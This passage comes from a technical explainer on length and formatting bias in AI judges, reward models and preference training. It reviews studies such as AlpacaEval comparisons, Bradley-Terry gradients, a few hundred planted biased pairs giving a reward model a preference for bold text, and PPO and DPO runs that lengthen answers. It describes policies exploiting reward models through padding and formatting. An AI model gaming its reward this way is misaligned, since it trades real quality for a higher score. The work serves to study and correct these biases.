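| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

On AdapAlpaca, the judge came within about a point of the human result each time. The length-controlled figures were far from the human votes on AlpacaEval, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence against the method. That comparison is unfair because people voted on answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled figure is meant to estimate the result at equal length. Compared with the human votes on AdapAlpaca, which are a better test, the length-controlled win rate was 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, 1.9 too low for the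 detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the last group. As with style control, the regression may have removed some real quality. AdapAlpaca also has a weakness, since it puts a 20-word answer and a 180-word reference in the same band.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of preference training came from length, by comparing Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. In the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO increased the average answer from 184 words to 267 and raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. In the 7-billion version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. About two-thirds to five-sixths of the gain remained when the lengths were matched, which suggests that DPO improved the answers as well as lengthening them.

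The reference answers provide another test, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote all of them and only the requested length differed. Its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, were again the baseline.

| Requested length | Average words | Entropy per answer | Win rate with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
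| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy kept rising in the longest band, but the win rate dropped. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for instance less consistency, but did not measure this directly. A model that must write 800 words on every question will sometimes pad its answers, and this seems to have lowered the win rate. The judge still preferred answers of about 700 words to the model's usual 364, on a set of instructions that includes many simple ones.

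### Differences between judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs designed to separate length from content. In the expansion test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions averaging 178. It was told to elaborate without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. A judge that picked the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 8 times, and called 12 ties, would score (30 − 8) / 50 = +0.44.

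A judge could also score low because it dislikes long answers even when they contain more. Soumik checked this with a truncation test, which paired 25 thorough answers of about 485 words with copies cut to about 40% of their length, so the longer answer was more complete. For formatting, the judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. A positive score means a preference for Markdown.

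| Judge | Expansion score | Chose the complete answer | Formatting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padding. GPT-4o and Claude did not, though they almost always recognised the complete answer in the truncation test. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but with 50 pairs, chance alone can shift a score by up to about 0.28 either way, so neither Claude's score nor GPT-4o's is distinguishable from zero. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

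Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. To see whether people share the judges' preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. Two people are too few to represent readers, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference depended on the subject. Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing. Steps and formulas may be easier to follow in a list, so some of this preference could be good judgement.

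Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Without seeing which model had written them, each model then ranked all eight answers to every question and scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

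Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval: 1.20 to 1.43) and an average score 0.59 points higher (0.53 to 0.64). These figures compare answers to the same question from the same judge, and adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. For comparison, the judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a larger gain, of 1.66 places when the judges saw two turns of the conversation and 3.00 places when they saw six.

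Ansari and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, and a longer medical answer may cite more sources or mention a risk that a shorter one omits. They accept that the association could reflect added detail, unnecessary words or both. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results do not show whether the answers the judges preferred were clinically better. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions, so content cannot explain those scores.

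### Scoring by rubric

The medical judges' scores rose with length even though the judges used a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. One of the five criteria was completeness, which longer answers often satisfy better, and the criteria of source quality and verifiability may also favor answers that discuss their evidence at greater length. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking without a rubric for 100 questions, but they used that check to study the judges' preference for their own answers, so it doesn't show whether the rubric strengthened or weakened the association with length.

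Soumik also tried a stricter procedure, in which the judge scored both answers on a rubric of accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, explained its reasoning step by step, and then repeated the process with the answers in reverse order. In the expansion test, this procedure increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude from −0.12 to +0.14, Llama from +0.44 to +0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from +0.24 to +0.36, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from +0.40 to +0.32. The rubric may not be responsible for the increases, because GPT-4o had already reached +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning and no rubric. Some of the smaller changes could also be due to chance.

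The same procedure also raised the judges' agreement with people. On 400 comparisons with human labels, Claude's rose from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A developer who chose a judging procedure for its agreement with people could therefore end up with one that favors padding more.

The results for student essays are more favourable to AI judges. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared models' marks with human graders' marks for the same essays. When Llama 3.1-70B gave one overall mark, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with essay length, but the human graders' marks were more closely tied to length. On ELLIPSE, one of the study's essay sets, a model's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with length, although this was somewhat higher than for the human graders. The study found that the models differed from people mainly in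 how strictly they marked. However, essay tasks usually set an expected length, unlike most questions to a chatbot.

A rubric's criteria probably matter more than whether a rubric is used. Length gave little advantage under the lawyers' checklists in *JudgmentBench*, which penalised irrelevant material. Neither the medical rubric nor Soumik's had a separate criterion for brevity, so a judge could give a padded answer full marks for completeness without deducting any for the padding.

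## How a reward model learns length and formatting

Labels from people and AI judges record which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that winning answers tend to share. A simplified reward model lets us calculate how strongly such a feature is rewarded.

### The first step of training

Suppose a reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, φ, such as its length, whether it contains a list and whether it contains bold text. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

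r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Training has to find the weights, w. If Δφ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is −log σ(w · Δφ). Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

gradient = −(1 − σ(w · Δφ)) Δφ

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each pair moves them in the direction of Δφ. The step is scaled by 1 − σ(w · Δφ), the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer, so the pairs it gets most wrong have the most influence.

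If all the weights start at zero, the factor is ½ for every pair, so the first gradient step points along the average of Δφ over the dataset. If chosen answers are on average longer and have more lists than rejected ones, this step makes the score rise with length and with lists.

A real reward model computes its own features with a neural network, but its last layer is usually the same kind of weighted sum as in the formula.

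*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted such features in 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Length is given as the average number of words, and each other feature as the percentage of answers that contain it. The last column is each difference divided by the feature's standard deviation, which can be calculated from the percentages for yes-or-no features.

| Feature | Preferred answers | Other answers | Difference | In standard deviations |
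|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 191.64 words | 159.77 words | +31.87 words | depends on the spread |
| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% | +7.17 points | 0.15 |
| Bold | 7.61% | 4.54% | +3.07 points | 0.13 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.52% | 15.77% | +2.75 points | 0.07 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, here are …") | 7.30% | 6.45% | +0.85 points | 0.03 |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | +0.11 points | 0.01 |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% | +0.12 points | 0.01 |

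All seven differences are positive, so the first step would reward all seven features. The raw differences don't show which feature it would reward most, because their sizes depend on the units. If a list counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average difference is 0.0717 for lists and 31.87 for length in words, which makes length seem more than 400 times as important. In thousands of words, the difference in length is 0.032, less than half the figure for lists. The unit changes both the weight and the number that the weight multiplies, so switching from words to thousands of words would cut the contribution of length to the score, after one step, by a factor of a million.

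Dividing by the standard deviation removes this problem. The paper's table doesn't give a standard deviation for length, but if it was below about 210 words, length had the largest difference after dividing. In a neural network, the size of the activations that carry a feature has the same effect as the choice of units, so training can pick up a feature faster if the network already represents it with large activations.

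Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the first training step credits both features for the same wins. Later steps partly correct this. As the weights grow, the pairs in which the longer answer lost get a larger factor and lower the length weight, and training settles where the updates from all the pairs cancel. The list coefficient in LMSYS's style control shrank in the same way when LMSYS added length.

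Zhang and colleagues also tested trained reward models, which gives a rough check on this account. They took answers with a given feature, removed the feature to make an otherwise identical copy, and counted how often each model scored the original higher. One model, FsfairX, had been trained on 700,000 pairs whose features they had also counted.

| Feature | Difference in the training pairs | Answer with the feature won |
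|---|---|---|
| Lists | +4.22 points | 68.5% |
| Bold | +0.66 | 95.5% |
| Affirmative opening | +0.39 | 59.5% |
| Links | +0.26 | 64.5% |
| Emoji | −0.12 | 15.0% |
| Exclamation marks | −0.52 | 28.5% |

The average difference correctly predicts the direction of the reward model's preference in all six cases, but its size doesn't predict how consistent that preference is. Bold had a much smaller difference than lists but won far more consistently. This can happen because a win rate counts how often the score went up, regardless of how much. The predicted direction was wrong for another model, Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. Winning answers there had slightly more bold text and slightly fewer exclamation marks, yet Zephyr preferred answers without bold and with exclamation marks. The average difference is a fair first guess at what a reward model will learn,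 but it is sometimes wrong.

### Credit for quality that the model cannot measure

Raters can be entirely indifferent to length and still produce a reward model that favours it. Suppose that raters care only about one key fact and pick the answer that contains it 90% of the time, whatever its length. Suppose also that in 80% of pairs the answer with the fact is the longer one. The longer answer then wins

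0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the comparisons.

If the reward model can detect the fact, training gives a large weight to the fact and none to length. If it can't, length is the only available predictor of which answer is preferred, and the best fit is a bonus of log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 points for the longer answer. Most real qualities fall between these two cases, because a reward model can detect them some of the time.

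| How often the model can tell which answer has the fact | Bonus for the longer answer | Predicted chance that a padded copy beats the original |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.05 | 74% |
| 75% | 0.94 | 72% |
| 95% | 0.46 | 61% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

The last column applies the bonus to two answers with the same content, such as the 33-word egg answer and its 85-word padded version. The raters in this example would have no preference between them. A model that can spot the fact three times out of four still gives length about nine-tenths of the full bonus, because length is the better clue, pointing to the right answer in 80% of pairs.

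More pairs of the same kind make the estimate of the length bonus more precise but don't remove the bonus. For a model that cannot recognise the fact, the estimate would fall between about 0.6 and 1.5 with 100 pairs, and between 1.00 and 1.09 with 10,000, approaching 1.05 instead of zero. To remove the bonus, a developer needs pairs in which the longer answer has the fact only half the time. The longer answer would then win half the comparisons, and even a model that cannot recognise the fact would give it no bonus.

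A reward model's preference for length is therefore poor evidence that its raters were biased. Singhal and colleagues measured correlations between length and score in real reward models, and raters like these could have produced them. The length bonus makes the model more accurate on answers that resemble the training pairs, but it also raises the scores of long answers that lack the fact, whether a person or a policy writes them.

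### A few hundred biased pairs

Real labels may also reflect a preference for formatting itself. Zhang and colleagues present two cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict because of formatting. In one, two answers calculated the same length for a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer but switched to the other when the researchers added bold text to it. Two selected cases don't show how often this happens, but GPT-4 Turbo also picked the bold version in 89.5% of the matched pairs, with ties counted as half.

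Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and removed the samples that contained bold text or lists, which left about 71,600 pairs. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per feature. Choosing the formatted answer 50% of the time would mean the model had no preference.

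| Biased pairs added | Bold version won | List version won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | not tested | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, chance can move a result by about seven percentage points, so the 57.5% in the first row is only just distinguishable from no preference (50%). The later increases are much too large to be due to chance.

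The gradient explains why so few pairs are enough. If neither answer in a pair has bold text, the bold entry of Δφ is zero and the pair doesn't change that weight. After the filtering, this was true of nearly all 71,600 original pairs. The added pairs all moved the weight in the same direction, and no pairs moved it back. The effect depends on how one-sided the labels are among the pairs that differ in the feature, however small a share of the dataset those pairs are.

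Natural labels are never that one-sided, and the test pairs came from the same procedure as the added ones, so the experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes would produce the preference. But ordinary data did no better. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback without the filtering or any added pairs preferred bold in 89.0% of the matched pairs and lists in 92.5%.

In a further test, removing every pair with bold text or lists brought both preferences close to 50%. But this discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on the hard conversational part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the model to split its score into one part that tracked formatting and one that did not. The preferences were then 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy was 72.8%.

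Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model that had learned to prefer bold text and lists, from training data with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, to select answers and train other models. As the number of candidate answers in best-of-n selection grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. For training, they started from a Llama 3 model that had not yet gone through preference training and hardly ever used bold.

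| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |

One round of DPO used only answers from the starting model, which contained little bold text for the reward model to reward. With three rounds, the policy generated new answers for each round, so a small increase in bold text after the first round gave the reward model more of it to reward in the second. PPO also scores new answers throughout training.

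The win rate roughly tripled over three rounds, so the models may well have improved in other ways too. But the win rate is adjusted for length and not for formatting, and the GPT-4 judge favors bold text, so formatting could again explain some of the gain.

The experiment also lacks a matching run without the biased pairs. The closest substitutes are two models that other developers trained from the same starting point, using their own reward models. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.74%, while the other used bold in 7.85% and lists in 57.44%. Evidently a model can become heavily formatted without a planted bias, and the table cannot show how much of the change came from the biased pairs.

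### The length direction inside a reward model

Formatting is easy to delete from an answer, but shortening the answer usually removes content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead removed the length signal inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces a score, it condenses the prompt and the answer into a list of activations, h, often thousands of numbers long. Some combination of these numbers may track length, though none is labelled that way.

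Fein and colleagues looked for that combination in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose solutions can be made much longer and still be correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, which brought it to 477 words.

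They recorded the activations for the verbose and the concise correct solutions and subtracted one average from the other:

p = (average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions), scaled to length one

The arithmetic resembles the average Δφ from the first training step, with long and short answers in place of winners and losers. The correction then removes from any new answer whatever lies along p:

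h′ = h − (p · h) p

With only two activations, h = (3, 4) and p = (0, 1), the result would be h′ = (3, 0). If the score is a weighted sum w · h, the corrected score is

r′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

Here p · h is how far the answer lies along the verbosity direction, and w · p is how many points the reward model gives for each unit of that distance. The correction takes points away from verbose answers if w · p is positive and adds points if it is negative. The developer doesn't need to retrain the reward model or know in advance whether it favors or penalizes verbosity.

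Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the correction. An unbiased model should do equally well whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution: before → after | Verbose correct solution: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
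| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

When the correct and incorrect solutions were about equally long, the older DeBERTa model's accuracy was at chance. Making the correct solution verbose raised its accuracy to 83.7%, which reflects a preference for long answers rather than skill at mathematics. The correction returned its accuracy to roughly chance.

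The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was the verbose one. The correction recovered most of the loss in three of them, but the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed.

A single direction seems to capture most of what these models represent about verbosity. A simple classifier could separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly using the newer models' activations, but after one direction was removed, it did little better than guessing for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The smallest Skywork model kept more of the distinction. The same kind of subtraction also reduced a bias against answers that admit uncertainty. Unlike length bias, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user could not be corrected this way, because removing its direction also reduced agreement with users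 who were right.

### What the change of sign means

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' losses to overcorrection, since the models' developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity. This explanation fits the gradient, because the length entry of the average difference can be positive or negative. If a developer selects pairs so that long-winded answers lose more often, training will push the length weight below zero. Length bias in a reward model then comes from its training data, and a developer who assumes that every reward model favours length could add a length penalty to a model that already penalises length.

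Tedium is a poor reason for the newer models to prefer a wrong answer, though a rater might fairly mark down a 477-word solution to a school arithmetic problem. The verbose versions also differ from the concise ones in more than length, because the rewriting prompt asked for extra explanation and context. The direction p therefore captures this way of expanding a solution as well as its length.

The same four models gave quite different results on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models that covers conversation and safety as well as reasoning. The newer models' scores rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they don't prove a bias towards length, but they do show that the newer models don't mark down long answers everywhere.

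The correction from the mathematics problems reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 to 0.07. In the newer models, it left the correlation about the same or raised it, as in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues read the increase as the removal of an unfair penalty, but a developer who wanted scores to be unrelated to length on this kind of material would see it as a change for the worse. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the five-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable. That limit is generous, since about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

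Even within mathematics, the newer models show almost no length penalty on ordinary answers. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each of 807 other GSM8K problems, without asking for any particular length. Among solutions to the same problem, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa. When each model's highest-scoring solution was chosen, the correction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the newer models' accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The newer models seem to penalize length mainly in solutions deliberately inflated to nearly three times the usual length.

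For open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt rather than reusing the one from mathematics. Before any correction, three of the four newer models slightly favoured longer answers to the same prompt, and AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured shorter ones. Most of these questions have no answer key, so we can't tell from these correlations whether the higher scores for longer answers were justified.

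## How optimization lengthens answers

A small bonus for length in the reward model can make the policy's answers much longer. The formula for the best possible policy lets us calculate how much longer, under some simplifying assumptions:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose that the score r includes a term aL, where L is the answer's length in tokens and a is the bonus per token. Suppose also that the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a symbol that earlier stood for the logistic function), and that the rest of the score is independent of length. The starting model then writes an answer of length L with a probability proportional to exp(−(L − μ)² / 2σ²). The optimum multiplies this by exp(aL / β), and completing the square gives

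exp(−(L − μ)² / 2σ²) · exp(aL / β) ∝ exp(−(L − μ − aσ²/β)² / 2σ²)

This is the same bell curve, shifted to the right:

mean length at the optimum = μ + aσ² / β

Suppose a starting model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, the reward includes a bonus of 0.002 points per token, and β = 0.1. An answer that is 100 tokens longer than another gets 0.2 more points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula it wins only 55% of comparisons if the two are otherwise equal. Yet training raises the mean length by 0.002 × 80² / 0.1 = 128 tokens, to 328. Only about one in 18 of the starting model's answers was at least that long. The trained model's answers are 64% longer on average, but on length alone they would beat the starting model's only about 56% of the time.

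The shift is proportional to the square of σ, so length should grow most on prompts where the starting model's answers already varied a lot in length. With a standard deviation of 20 tokens, as for a question with one standard answer, the mean would rise by 8 tokens. With a standard deviation of 160, it would rise by 512. Halving β doubles the shift.

### What the formula leaves out

The bell curve's thin tail limits the growth in the example, but real answer lengths don't follow a bell curve. Each extra token in the example multiplies an answer's weight by e^0.02, or about 1.02. If the starting model's long answers become rarer by less than 2% per token, the weights keep growing with length, and only a cap on length limits how long the policy's answers get.

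The rest of the score is also rarely independent of length. If length and the whole score are jointly normal, the shift in average length is their covariance divided by β. That covariance includes everything in the score that tends to rise with length. A reward model that gave no points for length but rewarded extra facts would therefore lengthen answers too, so growth in length doesn't prove length bias.

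The formula also holds only if every extra token earns the same bonus. If the score instead peaked at some length, optimization would pull answers towards that length. The formula describes an optimum that training may never reach. A real policy uses one network for all prompts, so a habit of writing long answers, learned on open-ended questions, may carry over to simple ones, such as questions about eggs.

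### Three experiments from 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of preference training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, labeled by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations labeled according to the prompts used to generate them. For example, if a model was told to write an unhelpful answer, that answer was labeled as the rejected one.

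To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared each band's average score before and after training. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the gain that remains at equal length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
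| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the policy raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers. The Stack answers started close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow, and scores on technical questions may also depend more on qualities other than length. For WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training were similar in length, which makes the comparison within length bands less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD.

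These percentages describe the score, and they count any useful content that came with the extra words as an effect of length. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences about the other options. The new answer was better but padded, though one example cannot show how often that happened.

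### A reward for length alone

In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer got one point if it was exactly the target length, and less if it was shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the starting model also wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the longest was kept.

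Twelve simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers. Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the win rate.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100; 50% | 203; 50% | 59; 50% |
| PPO with the reward model | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
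| The same without a KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the improvements from RLHF in these settings came largely from length.

But longer answers in the table did not always win more often. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won slightly less than half the time, while PPO with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, answers of 98 tokens did much better than answers of 163. Training on the length reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. They did not test this explanation directly, but results on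 two of the datasets were weaker without the penalty, which is consistent with it.

All the win rates come from AI judges, which often have a length bias, so the experiment cannot show that people would have found the two kinds of training equally good. The judges also did not compare the two trained models with each other, and two models can beat the same opponent equally often for different reasons.

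### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried seven ways to prevent the growth in length, four in the PPO stage and three in reward model training. The next table shows win rates against standard PPO, again according to the AI judges.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| Triple β | 120; 45% | 250; 45% | 97; 43% |
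| Rescale the scores in each batch | 128; 49% | 249; 46% | 82; 41% |
| Add a length penalty | failed | failed | 72; 44% |
| Leave out long answers | 127; 48% | failed | failed |
| Balance the preference pairs by length | no result | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
| Add pairs in which an answer to another prompt loses | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |
| Use only pairs with small score differences | 141; 44% | 244; 44% | 97; 50% |

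"Failed" means the reward did not increase during training. No change worked on all three datasets. Most shortened the answers on WebGPT considerably but usually also lowered the win rate. The starting models won 42%, 42% and 37% against standard PPO, so even the models with shorter answers kept some of the benefit of training.

Tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 roughly tests the formula for mean length, which predicts that growth will fall to a third of its original amount. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, below the predicted 43. On Stack, it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps and capped the length of the answers, so they may have been far from any optimum. The formula explains why a small bonus can have a large effect, but it predicted the amount of growth in these runs poorly.

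Balancing the pairs meant discarding some until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to those from standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the right answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

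Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair through several rounds of reward-model training to find out why the preference for length was so persistent. For most pairs, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero. In most pairs with large differences, the longer answer had won, and when the reward model was badly wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. The model may therefore have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs while learning little from the rest.

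Whether PPO lengthened answers depended on the reward. A refusal is often harmless and short, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise harmless answers, its scores fell slightly with length. PPO with that reward model did not make answers longer.

### What later work changed

These reward models were weak by current standards. On WebGPT, the standard one picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. Fein and colleagues found that later reward models can depend much less on length for ordinary solutions to mathematics problems. When Hu and colleagues compared answers of similar length, most of the gain from DPO remained. These later studies make it unlikely that length accounts for most of the benefit of preference training in general, though they don't refute the 2023 results, because they used other data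 and methods.

Preference training can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a version of GRPO that adjusts the reward based on answer length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew during that training, then shrank. The model evidently improved a great deal, at least in the AI judge's assessment, without ending up with longer answers.

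### DPO's sum over tokens

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. On the three datasets from 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that it raised the average length from 100 tokens to 164, from 203 to 248, and from 59 to 68.

One explanation is the way DPO calculates its implicit score. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

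score = β Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

If training makes every token of an answer 1% more likely than it was in the starting model, each token adds about 0.01 to the sum of log-probability ratios. Multiplying that sum by β = 0.1 gives a score of 0.05 for a 50-token answer and 0.5 for a 500-token answer, even though the change per token is the same.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, and learns too much from such pairs. The second part of this argument is only partly right. If P is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, DPO's update on one pair is proportional to

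(1 − P) × (Σ ∇ log π(chosen tokens) − Σ ∇ log π(rejected tokens))

where ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes a token likelier. A long chosen answer adds more terms to the first sum, which tends to enlarge the update. But the factor 1 − P shrinks as the difference between the scores grows, just as it does when training a reward model. Which effect wins over a whole training run is a question for experiment.

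Lu and colleagues took two groups of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, one in which the longer answer had won and one in which the shorter answer had. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each group and on the full dataset, both with standard DPO and with their own variant, SamPO. SamPO draws equal numbers of tokens at random from the two answers and adds up only those. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, it uses 100 from each. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The model scored 49.7% before this training.

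| Training pairs | Standard DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Shorter answer won | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| Full dataset | 52.0% | 52.8% |

When the shorter answer had won in every training pair, standard DPO lowered the model's accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 37.2% to 6.0%. With SamPO, accuracy was 33.9%. The two groups of pairs may differ in content as well as length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. But both methods used the same pairs, so the difference in their results suggests that the sum over tokens caused much of the drop.

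### Lengths that the training data never contained

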